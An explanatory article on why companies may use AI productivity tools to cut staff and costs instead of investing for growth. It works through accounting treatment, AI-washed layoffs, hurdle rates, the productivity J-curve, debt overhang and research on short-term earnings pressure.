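# Why companies may use AI productivity tools to cut costs and staff rather than as a long-term investment

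## What a company can do with the labour that AI saves

AI productivity tools let workers produce more per hour. Examples include coding assistants, which draft and correct software for programmers, and customer-support agents, which answer routine queries. A company that adopts such a tool needs less labour for the same output, so its managers can either produce the same amount with fewer people or produce more with the people they have.

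Suppose a company has 1,000 workers and a tool lets each of them produce 25% more. The company can make its old output with 800 people, 20% fewer than before, since 800 × 1.25 = 1,000. It can also keep all 1,000 and make 25% more, or choose a point in between, such as keeping 900 and making 12.5% more. If output per worker rises by a fraction p and the company wants total output to rise by a fraction g, it needs (1 + g) / (1 + p) times as many workers as before. It can reduce its headcount by laying people off or by not replacing those who leave.

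Staff can use the time AI saves to produce more of the same thing, but they can also clear a backlog, fix defects, retrain, or build a product that nobody had time for. Gibson (2026), in *Three steps for CFOs to turn AI time savings into business*, reports that Gartner, a research firm that advises executives, also suggests taking back work that outside suppliers now do, moving people to activities that bring in revenue, and improving forecasts and risk management. If the company does cut costs, it has to decide where the money goes. FCLTGlobal, an organisation that promotes long-term investing, calls this money an "AI efficiency dividend", which a company can spend on executive pay, return to shareholders, or reinvest in retraining, research and new products. It argues for reinvestment, as its mission would suggest.

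A company can also make no deliberate use of the time saved. In the example, each of the 1,000 workers now finishes eight hours' work in 6.4, which frees 1.6 hours a day per worker but eliminates no single job. Managers have to regroup the tasks and remove 200 posts to save on payroll, or find and assign extra work to achieve growth. Gartner's analysts think most organisations do neither well and lose most of the value. When Gartner surveyed 1,303 senior heads of business functions between January and April 2026, 23% said AI had reduced their headcount, 17% said it had increased it, and the remaining 60% reported neither. These figures rely on managers' own attributions, but they suggest that faster work does not automatically lead to a smaller workforce.

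### Why the two routes look different in a budget

In this invented example, each of the 1,000 workers costs $100,000 a year, the tool costs $2,000 per user, and severance is $30,000 per person. A company that keeps everyone spends $6 million on training and marketing and waits a year for the new customers to arrive. The first year's accounts would change as follows.

| Change in first-year profit, $ million | Cut to 800 workers | Keep 1,000 workers |
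|---|---|---|
| Payroll | +20.0 | 0 |
| Tool subscriptions | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Training and marketing | 0 | −6.0 |
| Extra sales | 0 | 0 |
| **Profit before one-off items** | **+18.4** | **−8.0** |
| Severance | −6.0 | 0 |
| **Profit after one-off items** | **+12.4** | **−8.0** |

Suppose that from the second year customers buy all the extra output, and that one worker's original output is worth $150,000 after materials. Keeping everyone then brings in an extra $37.5 million a year. At the end of year two, the company that kept its staff is still slightly behind, with a cumulative gain of $27.5 million against $30.8 million for the company that cut staff. At the end of year three it is well ahead, with $63.0 million against $49.2 million. A net present value calculation, which gives less weight to later money, would delay the crossover somewhat. If customers buy only half the extra output,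 the company that kept its staff never catches up. The finance department can calculate the payroll saving from a staff list, but the $37.5 million is a guess about how much customers will buy.

If an AI tool raises each worker's output by 25%, a company can keep everyone and sell the extra output, or produce the same amount as before and cut its payroll by 20%. Leaving aside the cost of achieving that gain, and assuming the company can sell everything at the old price, growth is more profitable whenever a worker's output before the gain was worth more than 80% of what the worker costs. Any company that covers its payroll already meets that condition. The case for cutting therefore has to rest on doubt that the extra output will sell, the length of the wait for the gains, or a need to show profit now.

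Finance chiefs seem to feel all of these. Gibson (2026), in *Enterprises risk undermining AI returns*, describes an August 2026 Gartner survey of 150 finance executives at organisations with revenue of at least $250 million. Of these, 51% expected sales to grow by only 2% to 5% in 2027. With that growth and steady prices, the company in the example would need between 816 and 840 workers, unless the tool itself helped it to win customers. Gartner's analyst Nauman Abbasi also warned of "rigid 12-month payback demands", meaning that a project must earn back its cost within a year. In the table, the company recovers its severance costs in under four months, but none of its training and marketing costs in the first twelve.

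Accounting rules add to the difference because they determine which spending counts against this year's profit. A company normally charges salaries to the year in which people earn them. It also charges training at once, even when the benefit will last for years. The IFRS Foundation's *Training Costs to Fulfil a Contract* (2020) explains why, in a committee decision under the accounting standards that companies in Europe and much of the rest of the world follow. An outsourcing firm had to train employees to understand a client's equipment, and its contract let it bill the client for the training. The committee concluded that the firm could not record the training as an asset, because employees can leave and the firm therefore has too little control over the benefit. In the United States, training costs on software projects are also "always expensed", according to Crowe's *FASB Revises Internal-Use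 Software Cost Guidance*, and KPMG notes that the revised American rule, mandatory for financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, does not change this.

Most companies rent their AI tools, and they mostly deduct the rent from this year's profit too. The IFRS Foundation decided in 2019 that, under international accounting standards, a contract that gives a customer only access to a supplier's cloud software is a service contract. Deloitte says the customer must often expense the cost of setting up and customising the software as well.

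Capital expenditure, by contrast, reduces profit gradually. A company that buys $120 million of servers and expects them to last six years charges about $20 million a year against profit. In the example, the payroll of 200 people therefore offsets the first year's charge on the servers. But the full $120 million in cash leaves the company at or near the time of purchase, and investors who watch cash flow will notice.

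One important exception applies to payroll. Forvis Mazars (2025) explains that American companies can capitalise the pay of employees who build software for internal use, but only for the hours they spend directly on the project, and not general overheads. A company can therefore treat part of a programmer's pay as an investment if the programmer builds its own AI tool, but it records a support worker's pay as a cost during a month spent learning to use that tool.

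Severance is the easiest of these costs to present favourably. Companies usually report it as a restructuring charge, a one-off item shown apart from normal running costs and often left out of the "adjusted" profit they present to investors. Both companies in the table spend $6 million on the change, but the one that lays people off can ask investors to disregard that sum, while the one that retrains them generally has to count it among its ordinary operating costs.

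A manager under pressure to show results will therefore find cuts much easier to defend than long-term investment, though nothing forces the company to make them. Finance departments also already lean towards gains that are easy to count. In a Gartner (2026) survey published in July, 45% of finance chiefs said their AI investments leaned towards productivity, and 20% said they leaned towards better decisions. Gartner argues that the benefit of doing a task faster soon levels off unless the company changes how it works.

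### What "laid off because of AI" can mean

An AI-attributed layoff is a layoff for which the company names AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. The phrase can describe at least five situations:

- AI already does the work.
- The company expects AI to do the work, and cuts before it does.
- The savings pay for AI.
- AI has damaged the company's market.
- AI is a cover for another reason.

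If AI already does the work, the company should have evidence from before the layoff, such as an AI support agent that resolves a known share of queries to a known standard. Afterwards, the company should handle the same volume without longer queues, new contractors or quiet rehiring. *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* (Rumage, 2026) reports that Salesforce, a business-software company, cut 4,000 customer-support roles in 2025 and credited its own AI agents. One could test that claim in this way, and rehiring would count against it. *Replacing workers with AI?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a Gartner forecast that by 2029 companies will rehire 30% of the employees they laid off because of AI, at a far higher cost.

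Chapman (2026) reports in *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI* that Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, justified a 14% staff cut partly by saying that engineers now finish in days what once took a team weeks. A speed-up like that, if real, would have made the cut possible. But a company with such productive engineers could equally well keep them all and build more, so Coinbase must have had some further reason for choosing to cut.

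In an anticipatory layoff, a company announces cuts while its AI system is still a pilot or a plan, and often spreads them over years. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive told investors in November 2025 that embedding AI in the company would lead to as many as 6,000 job cuts in the coming years. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, gives the obvious reason for doubt in the Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times: "it hasn't happened yet". Such cuts may be common. In one survey of more than 1,000 executives that Rumage cites, 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, and 2% said they had made large reductions because of AI they had actually put in place. An anticipatory layoff can be sincere, and it can also turn out to be right. A company would show sincerity by setting a budget and a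 timetable for the system and then putting it in place.

A company that cuts staff to pay for AI may have no tool that does the departing workers' jobs, and may not expect to get one. Meta said in April 2026 that it was cutting about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, for efficiency and to free money for other investments. It had already warned investors that its expenses for the year could reach $169 billion, with infrastructure and the pay of AI specialists driving the increase. *Google expands voluntary buyouts to 5 countries* (Mion, 2026) reports that Google extended a voluntary exit programme to five more countries in November, while heavy AI spending weighed on its parent company's share price. In such cases, one would expect AI spending to rise as payroll falls, cuts to reach teams whose work no AI tool affects, and the size of the cuts to depend on the budget gap rather than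 on how well any software performs.

Gibson reports that 54% of the finance executives in Gartner's August survey planned to fund increases in AI spending by cutting headcount and costs in selling, general and administrative functions. That figure combines staff cuts with other savings. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) gives a breakdown in which only a quarter named savings on headcount or consultants, while 23% were moving money from other departments' budgets and 46% had new money. Respondents could evidently give more than one answer, since the shares in the breakdown add up to more than 100%. Just 4% named savings from AI they already had as a source of funding.

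People can also lose their jobs because of AI at a company that does not use it. A homework-help website whose students now ask a chatbot instead needs fewer staff because it has fewer customers. In such cases, revenue falls before headcount does, rivals lose customers too, and output per worker need not rise. Output per worker does rise when AI is already doing the work, because the company produces as much as before with fewer people.

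The remaining possibility is that the company would have made the cut anyway. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, acknowledged in February 2026 that some companies are "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", though he added that some displacement is real (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). Admitting to falling sales can frighten investors, and blaming tariffs risks a quarrel with the White House, so AI is "the least bad reason" available, as Peter Cohan of Babson College told Rumage. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, cited by The Daily Upside, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble.

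AI is more likely to be a cover story for layoffs when the company already had a visible problem, such as missed targets or a hiring spree in 2021, when comparable companies that make little use of AI make similar cuts, and when the company's explanation changes with the audience. New York State offers a rough test of the last sign. Since March 2025, employers there have been able to tick a box for "technological innovation or automation" on the layoff notices the law requires. Rumage reports that Wired found none of the 160 companies that filed notices had ticked it, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which cite AI efficiencies elsewhere. This suggests that some companies change their explanation, but a company that cut staff to pay for data centres could leave the box empty in good faith.

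AI-washing, the name for this practice, originally referred to exaggerating the use of AI in products. Gartner (2017) applied it to software vendors that used the AI label too freely, by analogy with greenwashing, the exaggeration of environmental merit. American regulators adopted the same meaning. Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, warned companies against AI-washing in December 2023, according to Foley & Lardner's *Don't Buy The Buzzwords*. In March 2024, the commission announced settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over misleading statements about their use of AI, according to Winston & Strawn. By early 2026, journalists and analysts were applying the term to layoffs.

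Definitions of AI-washing differ. The research firm Forrester defines it as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation", which could include an anticipatory layoff by a company that is short of money but does believe in its AI plans. Altman's wording is narrower and more useful because it depends on whether the layoff would have happened without AI, though that is also the hardest thing for an outsider to observe. On the day of the announcement, a sincere anticipatory layoff and a cover story can look identical, since there is no working system in either case. Only the company's later conduct is likely to show which it was.

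Several of the five can also apply to the same layoff. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce within a few years, and later called the company's cuts "not really AI-driven, not right now at least". Amazon now says most of the cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy. According to the Times article, most analysts think the company wanted the money for data centres.

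## How falling firm value and cost pressure change the investment calculation

Companies usually compare projects by net present value, the sum of a project's future cash flows, each reduced for the wait, minus its cost today. Money that arrives later is worth less because the company could have put today's money to use in the meantime. If it could earn a yearly return of r elsewhere at similar risk, a cash flow C that arrives in t years is worth C / (1 + r)^t now. For a project that lasts n years:

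NPV = C₀ + C₁ / (1 + r) + C₂ / (1 + r)² + … + Cₙ / (1 + r)ⁿ

C₀ is today's cash flow, which is usually negative because the company has to pay for the project, and r is the discount rate. Managers call r the hurdle rate when they use it as the minimum yearly return they will accept.

Suppose a company can either buy an AI tool and train a team to use it, or lay the team off. Suppose also that the investment brings in nothing in its first year, and that the layoff saves money for two years, after which lost output cancels the savings.

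| $ million | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | NPV at 8% | NPV at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment with training | −10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **3.6** | **−0.6** |
| Layoff | −2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **2.5** | **1.9** |

The investment is the better project at a discount rate of 8%. The two projects tie at about 11%, and at 20% the investment loses money while the layoff still makes money, even though the tool and the team are the same. The investment's $5 million doesn't arrive until year five, so it is worth $3.4 million today at 8% and $2.0 million at 20%. The layoff's savings arrive so early that the rate hardly affects them.

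A company that judges projects by how quickly they pay back would choose the layoff at any discount rate, because the layoff recovers its cost in eight months. The investment takes almost three and a half years, far longer than the 12-month limit that Gartner's analyst warned about. Executives' tenure may also matter. FCLTGlobal puts the average tenure of a chief executive at 5.4 years, down from 8 years a decade ago. Without discounting, the investment catches up with the layoff in year four and overtakes it in year five, so a chief executive already a few years into the job may well leave before then.

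The most debatable numbers in the table are the zeros for the layoff from year three onwards. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) gives a reason to expect them. Rohde argues that managers see AI produce plausible work and conclude that it has replaced the staff's skill. The company later finds that it has lost the people who could check the work, diagnose unusual faults and train newcomers. The argument is conceptual, with no new data, so it is unclear how often this happens.

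At a company that hired too many people, nobody may have needed the team's output. In that case, the savings continue at $3 million a year, and the layoff is worth $10.0 million at a discount rate of 8% and $7.0 million at 20%. Even at a discount rate of zero, the layoff is worth $13 million and the investment $8 million. Such a company is right to cut staff whatever its hurdle rate, and its decision can be explained without short-termism.

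### Why hurdle rates rise, and how slowly

In textbook finance, the hurdle rate equals the cost of capital, which is the average return that lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much money each supplies. When interest rates rise, lenders charge more for new loans. Shareholders also want a higher return because they could now earn more on safe bonds.

A falling share price can have the same effect. Suppose investors expect a share to pay $8 a year indefinitely. They earn 8% if they buy it at $100, and 16% if they buy it at $50. A project that returns 10% is worth doing when the share price is $100, but at $50 the company would do better to buy back its own shares. But if the price halved because investors now expect only $4 a year, they still earn 8%, and the cost of capital has not risen. A fall in the share price therefore justifies a higher hurdle rate only to the extent that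 investors are demanding a higher return rather than expecting lower profits.

Companies adjust their hurdle rates to changes in the cost of capital more slowly than textbooks recommend. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) describes a database of the hurdle rates and capital costs that about 3,000 companies mentioned on calls with analysts. Changes in the cost of capital hardly affected hurdle rates within two years. The underlying paper, *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2023), estimates that a rise of one percentage point in a company's cost of capital raises its hurdle rate by 0.25 points after three to four years and by about 0.7 points after seven to eleven. Most companies update their estimate of the cost of capital every year, so ignorance does not explain the delay. Many managers said on the calls that a stable hurdle rate restrains wasteful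 expansion and shows investors that the company is prudent.

This makes it hard to argue that rising interest rates in 2022 pushed up hurdle rates and so led companies to switch from investment to layoffs within months. The paper's data end in 2021 and cover a period in which capital mostly became cheaper, so managers may respond faster when it becomes more expensive, but they would have to respond much faster for this explanation to hold. A finance chief who wants to stop projects quickly is more likely to freeze budgets or shorten the required payback period, and can do both without changing the official hurdle rate.

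But a company's hurdle rate may already be high enough to favor the layoff. Gormsen and Huber find that hurdle rates are on average 3 percentage points above the cost of capital, and that the gap is wider at companies with limited access to finance, high risk or little competition. Part of the gap is harmless, because some companies leave head-office overheads out of their cash-flow forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. If the company in the table has a cost of capital of 8% and adds the average 3 points, its hurdle rate is 11%, at which the investment and the layoff are worth the same. By 2020 the average American company's gap had widened to 5 points, which would raise this company's hurdle rate to 13%. At that rate the layoff is worth $2.2 million and the investment $1.6 million. A company can therefore turn down the better long-term project even without a crisis or a change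 in interest rates.

### Why a sound investment can look like a failure at first

The table assumes that managers know what the investment will return. In practice they watch early results, which can mislead. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that misleading early results are normal with technologies that are useful across the whole economy and require companies to reorganise around them, such as electricity, computers and probably AI.

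Suppose the company has 1,000 workers, and for a year they spend a tenth of their time learning the tool and redesigning how they work. Until the tool starts to help, measured output per worker falls by 10% while the payroll stays the same. The training and better procedures are valuable, but neither the company's accounts nor the national statistics record them as output. When the new procedures start to work, output rises without a matching increase in recorded investment, so the workers seem to have improved more than they have. On a graph, measured productivity first dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

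For a single type of investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive an expression for the size of the error, which one can write as:

true productivity growth − measured productivity growth = m × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here m is the unrecorded investment that accompanies each recorded dollar, s is recorded investment as a share of output, g_I is the growth rate of investment, and g_K is the growth rate of companies' existing capital. Suppose every dollar of AI software needs two dollars of training and reorganisation, the software amounts to 2% of output, and investment is growing 20 percentage points faster than existing capital. Measured growth is then too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points a year. Once investment grows more slowly than existing capital, measured growth is too high.

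To estimate m, the three economists compared companies' recorded assets with their share prices. Each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with roughly $2 to $3 of market value, which they interpret as evidence of other, unrecorded investment. In the published version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure, after adjusting for investment related to computer hardware and software. The method assumes that investors recognise the hidden investment and price it correctly. If they always do, managers have little reason to fear the dip.

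There is also evidence that the dip is partly a real loss. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Factories whose AI use was one standard deviation higher were 1.33% less productive, after controlling for many other differences. When the researchers tried to isolate AI's own effect, they estimated a loss of about 44%, but this applies only to factories on the margin of adopting AI, and they warn against treating it as typical. Factories that used AI also held more half-finished stock, bought more robots and shed workers in the short term.

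The early adopters that survived the dip in productivity later grew faster on average. Greater AI use was associated with 0.8% employment growth over four years in which employment in the sector fell by 1.5%. Older factories lost the most productivity, and about half of that loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. These results concern industrial AI from before the spread of chatbots and coding agents, so the size of the dip may be different for an office that adopts a coding assistant today. But they suggest that a factory can both cut jobs and invest for the long term, so staff cuts during adoption do not prove that a company has given up on growth.

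Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but that the gains did not fully carry over into software output or employment. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which colleagues check changes before the company uses them. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. A manager who looked only at finished software might conclude that the tool had failed, when the company needed to invest in code review.

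A failing project looks the same in its first year as one that will pay off later, and *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) warns against assuming that gains will follow whenever early performance is weak. National figures cannot yet settle whether they will. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects of AI on overall productivity so far, which is consistent with both the early part of a J-curve and gains that stay small.

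The dip may also influence when companies reorganise. According to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), research by Goldman Sachs suggests that the wider shake-out from a technology tends not to happen until a recession. One plausible reason is that a company loses fewer sales by disrupting its work when customers are already buying less. Cost pressure would then bring forward changes that the company would probably have made eventually.

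### When it pays to wait

If early results are hard to interpret, a manager can sensibly postpone the investment. Suppose the AI investment in the table is equally likely to return twice the amount shown or nothing. The average return is unchanged, so investing now is still worth $3.6 million at an 8% discount rate. But if the company waits a year, learns which outcome to expect, and invests only if the returns will be double, the opportunity is worth $8.0 million today. The company gives up a year of returns but avoids a 50% chance of wasting $10 million.

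Economists call this approach real options because an opportunity to invest resembles a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. *Investment under Uncertainty with Strategic Debt Service* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2007) cites a 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck as the standard treatment. Companies seem to behave this way to some extent. Gormsen and Huber found that when risk increases, hurdle rates rise more at companies whose assets are hard to resell.

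Waiting makes less sense if the company can learn about the tool only by using it, or if a rival takes its customers in the meantime. A small pilot is often a good compromise because it provides most of the information at a fraction of the cost of full adoption.

Uncertainty is also a reason to postpone layoffs. A company that dismisses a team pays severance, loses what the team knows, and has to recruit and train replacements if the AI tool works less well than expected. The value of waiting can therefore explain why a company delays an AI programme or stops hiring, but it does not easily explain large layoffs made in anticipation of AI's benefits.

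### What a fall in the company's value changes

Apart from any effect on the hurdle rate, a fall in a company's value can make investment harder by raising the cost of outside funding, leaving the owners with too little of a project's gains, or making it more expensive to pay staff in shares.

**Outside finance becomes more expensive.** Companies prefer to pay for projects from their own earnings, then by borrowing, and only then by selling new shares. Myers (1984), in *Capital Structure Puzzle*, attributes this order to managers knowing more about the company than investors do. Investors suspect that a company sells shares when its managers think the price is too high, so they offer less for new shares.

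Suppose a company has 10 million shares that are really worth $20 each, and it must sell new shares to raise the $10 million for the AI investment in the table. Raising and investing the money would increase the company's total value from $200 million to $213.6 million. If the market price is $16, the company sells 625,000 new shares and each share ends up worth $20.10, so the existing owners gain. If the price has fallen to $10, the company must sell 1 million new shares and each share ends up worth $19.42. The existing owners would then be better off without the investment, even though it is worth more than it costs. This happens only if the market undervalues the company. If the shares really are worth only $10, selling them at that price costs the existing owners nothing extra.

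A layoff costs less upfront than a long-term investment and soon frees cash that the company can spend without outside approval. Layoffs therefore appeal to a company that cannot borrow or sell shares on reasonable terms.

The owners of a heavily indebted company may reject a profitable project because much of the return would go to the lenders. Stewart Myers described this problem, now called debt overhang, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, a 1977 article with an earlier draft, Myers (1976). Suppose a company owes $100 million and its assets are worth only $90 million. Without new investment, the lenders will take all $90 million when the debt falls due, and the owners will get nothing. The company then finds a project that costs $10 million and returns $15 million. If the owners pay for it, the assets rise to $105 million and the lenders receive the full $100 million they are owed.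 The owners would get back only $5 million of the $10 million they put in, so they refuse the project even though it would create $5 million of value.

If the assets had been worth $120 million, the lenders would already have been safe and the owners would have kept the whole $15 million. In this example, the owners no longer want the project once the assets are worth less than $95 million. In general, they invest only if the project is worth more than its cost plus the debt it would have to cover. Here the project is worth $15 million, which is less than its $10 million cost plus the $10 million of debt.

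Myers applied the argument to marketing, new technology, recruitment and employee training as well as new factories. A company has to keep spending on these to keep its value, but owners under heavy debt may decline to pay for any of them. The lenders could in principle require the company to accept every worthwhile project, but they cannot see what each project is worth, and managers who do not want one can always give a pessimistic forecast. The lenders could also forgive part of the debt, which would leave everyone in the example better off if they could agree on terms. If the owners can finance the project with new debt that weakens the older lenders' claims, they may invest too much instead of too little.

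**Share-based pay dilutes owners more when the share price falls.** Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares. A $100,000 grant takes 500 shares at a price of $200 and 1,250 at $80. If a company with 500 million shares grants that amount to each of 10,000 employees every year, it issues 5 million new shares a year at $200, or 1.0% of the total. At $80, it issues 12.5 million, or 2.5%.

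The company can buy back shares to offset this, but that takes $1 billion in cash each year when the whole company is worth $40 billion instead of $100 billion. It can also give smaller grants, but it then risks losing the people it most wants to keep. Those people have already taken a loss, because the 500 shares they received at $200 each have fallen from $100,000 to $40,000 in total value. Cutting staff reduces the number of grants, which gives managers another reason to do it, but this only partly solves the problem. If the company lays off a fifth of these employees, it still issues 2.0% new shares a year, twice as much as before the price fell.

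### Why managers cut even when investors are not fooled

A solvent company may sacrifice a good project to please shareholders, and economists have had some trouble explaining why. Shareholders' impatience is not enough to explain it. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that a trader does not have to hold a share until the investment pays off. If investors recognise a good project, the share price rises when they hear of it, so even someone who sells a week later benefits. It is also unclear that investors have become less patient. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites high share prices relative to earnings as a reason for doubt, since people who care only about this year's profit would not pay so much.

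In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) built a model in which managers who care about the share price have a motive to be short-sighted, even though investors are fully rational. Many economists had thought that these managers had no such motive.

In the model, a company's underlying earnings consist of a lasting part and a temporary part due to luck. Nobody can observe the two separately, so investors use reported earnings to forecast future earnings. Managers can secretly raise this year's earnings by an amount b if they accept a loss of c(b) next year, for instance by skipping a project that would have earned more than the cost of capital. They skip the least profitable projects first, so each extra dollar they bring forward reduces next year's earnings by more than the one before.

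Managers also care about today's share price. Stein represents this by assuming that they sell a fraction π of their shares now and keep the rest. One more dollar of reported earnings leads investors to raise their forecast for every future year by α dollars, which adds α / r to the share price. Managers go on bringing earnings forward until the benefit equals the cost:

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

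The left-hand side is what the last dollar brought forward costs next year. If managers do not care about today's price, π is zero and the cost is 1 + r, so they reject only projects that return less than r. If π is positive, they also reject some projects that return more than r. Stein interprets c′(b) − 1 as the hurdle rate that managers apply. With a cost of capital of 8%, a π of only 5% and an α of 0.1, the hurdle rate is about 21%. If managers applied that rate to every year of the projects in the table, they would choose the layoff.

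Investors know that managers do this and allow for it. Suppose every company adds $5 million to earnings of $100 million. Investors see $105 million, subtract the usual $5 million and value each company correctly. If one manager does not add the $5 million and reports $100 million, investors cannot tell, so they subtract $5 million anyway and undervalue the company. Everyone would be better off if all managers stopped, but each one has a reason to continue. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

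The argument depends on investors being unable to see the sacrifice. Stein expects companies to start by cutting investments that look like ordinary running costs, such as extra staff to look after clients, and to cut buildings and equipment last, because investors can easily see that spending. For AI, this implies that a company under pressure would protect its data centres and cut its training, which counts as a running cost.

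Stein gives one suggestive case. Analog Devices, a semiconductor company, invested in small technology firms through a subsidiary, and at first their losses did not appear in its profits. In 1985 a change in accounting standards forced it to include them. Its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research spending kept growing quickly. This case covers only one company, and Stein called for a broader study.

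A layoff fits the model less well than a cancelled training course, because companies usually announce large layoffs. But investors cannot see whether the people who left were idle or were building next year's product. Stein noted a similar ambiguity after leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money. Costs fall and profit margins rise, and outsiders can easily mistake a cut in investment for better efficiency. An executive who credits AI for a layoff encourages investors to assume the company no longer needed those people, and investors have little means of checking.

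The economist Michael Jensen took nearly the opposite view of this pressure. He argued that managers like to run large organisations and spend shareholders' money on favourite projects, and that market pressure forces them to stop wasting it. Both theories predict lower costs and less investment when pressure rises, and both could be right about different companies. Stein accepts that researchers cannot easily distinguish the two using company accounts, because the accounts do not show the investments most at risk. Researchers have therefore looked for less direct evidence, such as how companies behave when they are about to miss an earnings target.

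This pressure should also grow as a company matures, because each year's earnings become a better guide to the next year's. Investors learn little from the current earnings of a start-up whose main product does not exist yet, so α is small and managers gain little by inflating those earnings.

Aghion and Stein (2008), in *Growth versus Margins*, use a related model to explain why a company might swing abruptly from growth to cost-cutting. A manager divides a fixed amount of effort between raising sales and raising the margin, or profit on each sale. Investors want to know how able the manager is, and they learn most from whichever result the manager is working on, so they reward growth if they believe the company is pursuing it. The manager then pursues growth for too long after the market has started to fill up, because a slowdown in sales would hurt the share price. Once the company switches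 to margins, investors start to reward those instead, and the company neglects growth.

Amazon is the main example. Jeff Bezos told shareholders that the company had spent four years focused on growth and then almost two on lowering costs before it could balance the two in 2001. An AI tool that raises output per worker would serve either strategy, so the choice may depend on what investors are rewarding when the tool becomes available. After tech shares fell in 2022, investors were rewarding lower costs.

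### Companies with plenty of cash

Several of these mechanisms fit the largest technology companies poorly. When Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta announced major layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023, they had large cash reserves and could borrow cheaply. They did not need to sell shares to pay for AI tools or training, and they were nowhere near default, so neither expensive outside finance nor debt overhang can explain the layoffs. In Stein's model, ample cash protects against short-sighted behaviour, because a company that can pay for its own projects has less reason to worry about its current share price. The threat of a takeover, another source of pressure in the model, is also remote at Alphabet and Meta, whose founders control most of the votes.

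A fall in the share price still affects these companies through dilution and their executives' own wealth, because they pay executives and many other employees in shares. The protection their cash gives them may also be shrinking. Meta's warning about its 2026 expenses suggests that even a very profitable company can reach the point where spending more on data centres leaves less for payroll. Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres, is already more exposed to lenders. The theory best fits indebted companies and smaller, loss-making software firms that pay staff largely in shares and need to raise money again before their AI investments have had time to pay off.

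## Studies of how short-term earnings pressure affects investment and jobs

Analysts at banks and brokers forecast a listed company's earnings per share, which are its profit divided by the number of shares. Investors call the average or median of these forecasts the consensus. A company that earns a cent per share less than the consensus is hardly worse off than one that matches it. If managers behave very differently when they would narrowly miss the consensus, they are probably responding to it rather than to the state of the business. Much of the evidence on short-termism relies on this comparison. Some of it concerns companies with plenty of cash, where a shortage of money cannot explain layoffs.

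### What finance executives say they would do

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed finance executives at 401 companies and interviewed 20 others. They asked what a company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% of executives at listed companies said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8% said they would alter accounting assumptions.

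A second question described a project that returns 16% a year at a company whose cost of capital is 12%. The project carries no unusual risk, so the company should accept it. But it reduces this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts' consensus forecast is $1.90 a share. The executives estimated how likely their company was to go ahead in four situations.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average chance, all listed companies | Technology companies | Other companies |
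|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 74% | 81% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 51% | 61% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 45% | 58% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 46% | 54% |

The project and its cost are the same in every row. A company with a hurdle rate above 16% would refuse the project even in the first row, but high hurdle rates cannot explain why the average chance of accepting it falls by 21 percentage points when doing so would mean missing the consensus earnings forecast.

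The 59% is the average chance executives gave of pursuing the project. Only 10% of them ruled it out, and two-thirds put the chance at 60% or more. The survey therefore does not show that "the majority of managers" would avoid such a project, although *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) cites it as showing this.

About 90% of technology companies, a group that here includes biotech, would cut discretionary spending to protect their earnings, and 72% would delay a project, compared with 79% and 53% of other companies. But there were only about 40 technology companies, and they were also less likely to accept the 16% project when it did not cause them to miss their earnings target. The effect of missing the target was only about four points larger for them than for other companies. Profitability made a clearer difference, as 71% of companies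 that were losing money would delay a project, compared with 51% of profitable ones.

In the interviews, 18 of the 20 executives acknowledged a trade-off between delivering earnings now and making the best long-term decisions. The measures they described included postponing or eliminating hiring and delaying or cancelling software spending. A company that did both would employ fewer people and adopt new tools more slowly.

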